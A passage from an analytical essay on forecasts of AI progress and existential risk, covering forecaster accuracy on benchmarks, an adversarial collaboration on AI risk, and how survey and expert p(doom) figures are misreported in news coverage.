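Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters especially, but they overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

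LEAP's experts made a similar mistake about AI more recently. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

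The test's problems change regularly, so later scores may be lower, though the institute will count the best one. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 33% means five solved problems. Earlier models had solved one each, and 14% would have meant about two. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but this one result is much weaker evidence than the four misses in the tournament.

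People who expect fast progress have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Their median forecasts were as follows:

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
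|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
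| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

Forecasters who expect fast progress sometimes overestimate it. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. It later estimated that the speed-up reached the level it had originally estimated only late in the year.

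Most of the events that AI Impacts' respondents forecast haven't happened yet, so their revisions are a more useful guide to reliability than outcomes. Since 2016 they have moved the date for HLMI earlier but the dates for most of the narrower tasks later. If the later answers are more accurate, the earlier ones put HLMI too late and most of those tasks too early. But a revision is only a change of opinion, and the later answers could be less accurate.

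### Why the errors matter more for dates

The clearest errors, on benchmarks, suggest that many forecasters expect capable AI too late. Whether capable AI would kill or disempower people is a separate question, as this formula shows for someone who thinks only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(capable AI by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050, if there is capable AI by then)

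Suppose a researcher puts the chance that capable AI arrives by a certain date at 40%, and the chance of disaster if it does at 10%, which makes a 4% risk. After a few years of surprising benchmark scores, she raises the first figure to 80%, and the risk doubles to 8%. If she had set no deadline, she might already have given capable AI a 90% chance of arriving eventually. Raising that to 95% would move the risk only from 9% to 9.5%. AI Impacts' general question about extinction has no deadline, so faster progress gives respondents little reason to change their answers.

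Earlier arrival could still make the second factor larger, as LEAP's experts believe, but no benchmark score has tested that.

### From near questions to distant ones

Experts' long-run estimates would be easier to trust if people who forecast the next three years well also forecast the longer term well. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

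Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the record doesn't clearly favor the experts, even though they gave higher probabilities to the advances in AI that occurred. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster was more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, or one that extended the current trend. The second method can't be used for extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

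Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts of extinction helps, because most forecasters might share the same biases. Pooling cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it couldn't correct the tournament's forecasts about AI, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

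Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

Questions that are easy to score may also miss what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, which more than 1,300 forecasters had given a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They do support forecasts of economic effects, which are harder to define but closer to what a government needs to know.

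More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Two sides that argued for weeks

If good forecasters disagree because they know different things, talking should bring their estimates closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned participants were experts in the field, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The two sides spent many hours reading and debating each other's arguments. The institute published *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* in 2024.

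The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. Both also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

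The journalist Dylan Matthews infers that the disagreement doesn't come from a lack of information or of contact with other views, because the project supplied plenty of both. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study's own explanation, that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. For example, someone who starts from how slowly the world usually changes will want extraordinary evidence for extinction within a lifetime, while someone who starts from how unusual a more intelligent rival would be will want strong evidence that people could stay safe, so both can read the same paper and think it supports them.

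The two sides were much closer on the broader question of how likely AI is to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the skeptics thought AI could do serious harm, but mainly doubted that it would destroy humanity this century.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how far apart experts usually are. It does support Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people's estimates depend heavily on their initial beliefs. It also casts doubt on whether evidence from the next few years will produce agreement.

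### Deciding without a reliable number

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide something, and any decision relies on an estimate, stated or not. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people check later who was right. This check works for forecasts about AI progress, but much less well for forecasts about extinction.

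How good an estimate has to be depends on the decision. A commenter on Gary Marcus's newsletter argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to specific choices. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. Counting only the money, the rule is worth adopting if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. Ministers who put the chance at 1%, 10% and 30% should all vote for it. If the rule costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 20%, and only the minister who puts the chance at 30% should vote for it.

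Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against drastic measures than against modest ones, and they make nearly the same distinction themselves. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recommends investing in society's resilience to harm. They accept some precaution, but they want a stronger justification for restrictions meant to prevent a harm nobody has yet demonstrated, particularly if those restrictions fall on companies that aren't responsible for it.

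Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how politicians understand the figures. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the person's estimate were about a thousand times lower. They would rather people state their fears in words than as numbers, which officials then turn back into vague impressions.

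However, their essay also says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He accepts that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high. In the trillion-dollar example, a government that rejects the rule because no estimate is reliable is still acting as if the chance of disaster were below 20%.

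## How the figures are reported

Few people read the surveys. Voters and ministers mostly learn of the estimates from talks, news reports and headlines, where several of the best-known figures differ from those in the surveys.

### Half of AI researchers

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, did much to popularize a claim about AI researchers that spread through talks, podcasts and opinion pieces in spring 2023. The version on his website, quoted in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023), was that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will "go extinct from their inability to control AI".

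The figure "half of AI researchers" comes from the control version of the extinction question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers and heard from 738. Of these, 162 answered the control version, and 81 of them gave a probability of 10% or more.

Harris and Raskin also used the result in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, ask readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it see a 10% chance of a crash. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, repeated the claim in Time. The wording kept shifting:

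| Where | Who saw at least a 10% chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 survey | 81 of 162 respondents | Loss of control over AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI systems |
| Harris's website | Half of AI researchers | Extinction because humans can't control AI |
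| Tegmark in Time | Half of AI researchers | Extinction caused by AI |
| Harris on Twitter | "50%" | "EVERYONE DIES" |

The Times essay is the most careful of the retellings, since it keeps the disempowerment, in brackets. But it combines two questions. The 700 are everyone who took the survey, while the half is half of the 162 people who answered the control version. "Future A.I. systems" is close to the wording of the general version, which had 149 answers and a median of 5%. The median is the 75th answer, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have given 10% or more. The essay's sentence is therefore slightly wrong for the general version. For the control version, it gives the wrong number of people and a broader cause than the question did.

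The essay also describes the respondents as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts invited people who had published at either of two conferences in 2021, wherever they worked.

The airplane comparison makes the risk vivid, but it leaves out the other half of the engineers. On the older question about the five outcomes of HLMI, a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, which is like a quarter of the plane's engineers saying it can't crash. A flight also ends within hours, whereas the survey question had no time limit. Sundin objects that there is no airplane yet, and that asking today's researchers about AGI is like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. This is a good reason to doubt how much researchers can know, but it doesn't affect whether Harris reported their answers correctly.

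### Mistakes in the corrections

Sundin gives the question a response rate of 4% by dividing its 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited to the survey. This counts everyone who saw a different version as having refused to answer. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the response rate that matters for bias is the 17% for the whole survey. The small number of answers does make the result less precise, since chance alone could move a result of 50% by about eight percentage points in either direction.

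Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, calls the claim false and finds it quite a stretch to go from 81 people to half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. The sample's size matters less than whom AI Impacts invited and who chose to reply, since pollsters routinely describe a whole country after talking to a thousand voters. The result held up a year later in the 2023 survey, when 51% of the 661 people who answered the same question gave at least 10%. The claim would have been accurate if it had referred to "half of the researchers who answered."

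Sundin also accuses Harris and the others of choosing the question with the higher number. They did choose the one with the higher median, which was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general one. But the choice makes much less difference to the share of people who answered 10% or more. On the general question, which asked about five outcomes, 48% of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example. Harris could have quoted that result, which came from more than three times as many respondents, and his talk would have been about as alarming.

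Sundin offers a parody headline in which AI researchers see a 50% chance of paradise, to show how easily the same survey could be used to give the opposite impression. The closest actual result is that 110 of the 559 respondents, about a fifth, gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance.

### Five percent in January 2024

When AI Impacts released its 2023 results, headlines reported 5%, the median answer to the general version of the question. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* leaves disempowerment, which the question also covered, out of its title. The article's first sentence gives 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but that event comes from the version that named loss of control, which had a median of 10%.

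In *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, an article for the science site IFLScience, Felton (2024) keeps the full wording, including disempowerment, but calls the 5% the "mean prediction". The mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high.

Leaving out disempowerment makes the finding sound worse than it was, but calling the median a mean makes it sound milder. Readers therefore can't correct for such errors just by assuming that journalists exaggerate.

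Felton also repeats the researchers' own mistake when he quotes them as writing that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, estimated "a greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. Their abstract has "at least" instead, which must be right because the 51.4% comes from the control version, where the median answer was exactly 10%. If more than half of those respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The difference between the two wordings can be large because so many people choose round numbers.

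The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reports the statistic more accurately. It states that most respondents saw a 5% or greater chance, which is nearly what a median of 5% means. But it too omits disempowerment, and it replaces HLMI with "superintelligence", which most people in the field reserve for machines far beyond human ability.

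The Examiner also gives 2047 as the year by which AI has a 50% chance of outperforming people on all 39 sample tasks in the survey, such as writing a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's. The 2047 forecast was for every possible task, not only these 39. For most of the 39, respondents expected at least a 50% chance within a decade, as the Examiner reports in the same paragraph.

Headlines emphasized the exact percentage, but Grace told New Scientist that researchers' general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". The Examiner repeats these remarks.

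### Ten percent in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and whose estimate came up earlier, replied that Coxon was correct. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's next sentence: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that today's chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

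The body of the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to Hubinger alone and gives the period as "within the next decade". According to the summary above it, "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" estimate more than a 10% chance "this decade". That combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, which neither of them had done. Ten years from September 2026 is 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2030 at the latest. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance within ten years would be only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

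Other outlets changed who had made the estimate, or what kind of statement it was:

- 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, attributes the figure of more than 10% to Coxon and describes him as a leading safety researcher. The article relays a Business Insider story, so the mistake may have begun there.
- McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, has an accurate headline, but the page title that Fox Business supplied for web browsers is "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". People admit facts they would rather hide. Hubinger had volunteered an opinion.

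Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate. No field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI, so he thinks giving a number suggests expertise that nobody has. He is probably right about how people hear the number, but without it they would have had only Coxon's "could", which is compatible with both 1% and 90%. The important word in Hubinger's sentence was "personally", which is easily lost in a headline.

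Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, but it is one person's estimate and concerns a different event. It doesn't show what his colleagues think. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That claim is about a whole workforce and could be checked with a survey, but Marks didn't cite one.

### Geoffrey Hinton's ten percent

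The day after Hubinger's post, the BBC's Newsnight interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked if he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was "greater than 10%". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" to him, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He thought putting the risk as low as 1% would be very foolish.

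The 10% came from Derbyshire's question. She had taken the number from the previous day's news and Hinton accepted it, so his answer does not independently confirm the first estimate. If she had asked about 5% or 15%, he might well have called that reasonable too.

Hinton's own figure is 10% to 20%, which he has given for some time. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese column about an interview he later gave to the Guardian, reports that he applies it to the next few decades. In the same column, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that the number has no basis in science or research and doesn't become scientific because a scientist gave it. Hinton replies that he isn't predicting anything but wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he points out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

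If that is all the number is for, nobody should average it with other people's or use it to calculate a yearly risk. But Hinton's reply doesn't fully answer Huang's objection, because the car comparison works only if the number is roughly right. People refuse the car because the chance is one in ten. They would get in if it were one in ten million, as they do every day.

### Lists of p(doom)

Reporters often respond to a new estimate by lining it up with older ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hubinger's figure beside Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's 20% and a 25% from Dario Amodei. International Business Times Australia lists Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and calls their estimates "different numbers on the same claim". With the definitions filled in, they are about several different claims:

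| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Hinton, to the Guardian | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization | None given |
| Yudkowsky | Near certainty | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods |

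Someone could agree with Amodei's 25% and still put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at 1%, even though his range looks more alarming than Hubinger's figure. Yudkowsky's near certainty assumes that someone builds the machine, so he could give a much lower overall figure if he expected governments to stop anyone from building it.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), another Axios article, has a longer list. At the top is the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%. At the bottom is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who declines to give a number and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In the text, Scribner explains that people mean different things by "doom" and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and he quotes Hinton's remark to CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

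But the article also contains a bar chart from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, labeled as showing catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities rank highest, at 21.5%. In that study, a harm could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. Because the headline is about AI killing us all, many readers will surely take the 21.5% for the chance that it does so by 2030.

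### LEAP's three scenarios

Forecasters can also misreport their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute first described LEAP's 23% for rapid progress by 2030 as a probability. It later corrected the description to say that 23% was the average share of the panel that experts expected to choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate".

A share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert is certain that 23 of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" and the other 77 will choose "moderate", the average forecast for "rapid" is 23%, even though every expert is sure that "rapid" will lose.

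"Rapid" could also win more than 23% of the time. With three options, it can come first with just over a third of the votes. If it got that many whenever it won and none otherwise, an average share of 23% would mean it won about 69% of the time (0.23 divided by a third). Since the experts forecast only shares, their 23% is compatible with any chance of winning from zero to about 69%.

The correction also matters for comparisons. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. AI experts may be more bullish than economists, but comparing that figure with LEAP's 23% doesn't show it.

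The scenario names can also mislead. Panelists choose the closest match, so those who choose "slow" may not expect everything in that scenario to happen. Even someone who expects AI to stop improving tomorrow has to choose "slow".

### Extinction figures for a question about obsolescence

The 2025 paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* addresses the question in its title with figures for human extinction rather than obsolescence. This is understandable, because the extinction figures are the ones in circulation, and one could argue that extinction is the most extreme form of obsolescence.

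Even if obsolescence is defined to include extinction along with all the milder cases, the extinction estimates don't give its probability, which would be at least as high as that of extinction and possibly much higher. A reader who takes those estimates as the answer will think that AI researchers give obsolescence a 5% or 10% chance. Yet in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the same researchers gave even odds that by 2098 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For obsolescence in the technical sense, a reader who relies on the extinction estimates will therefore put the chance at about a tenth, when the researchers' forecast about work puts it at one half by the end of the century.

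News reports similarly turn warnings about loss of control into warnings about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cites Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, among the pioneers and quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An irreversible loss of control is disempowerment, which people could survive. Christiano may also fear extinction, but this quotation doesn't show that, and it doesn't give a numerical probability.

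### A better headline

Some reporting gets this right. NDTV's article on the Newsnight interview includes Derbyshire's question, with its percentage and decade, as well as Hinton's answer and caveat, so readers can see that he was agreeing to someone else's number and didn't think anyone could calculate a better one. The headline also includes his hedge that a 10% risk "Isn't Unreasonable".

Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, is a good model for reporting survey results. She warns against taking a median estimate of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. She also charts every respondent's answer as a separate column, which shows a change that the median doesn't. The median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%.

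A headline has no room for a chart, but it has room for more than Gizmodo's "Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction". That headline lacks half of the event and has no period, no number of respondents and no statistic. The missing period is the hardest to supply, because the general version of the question didn't have one. But the version limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%, from 655 answers, so Gizmodo could have used that result and written:

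**Median AI researcher in survey of 655 puts chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years at 5%**
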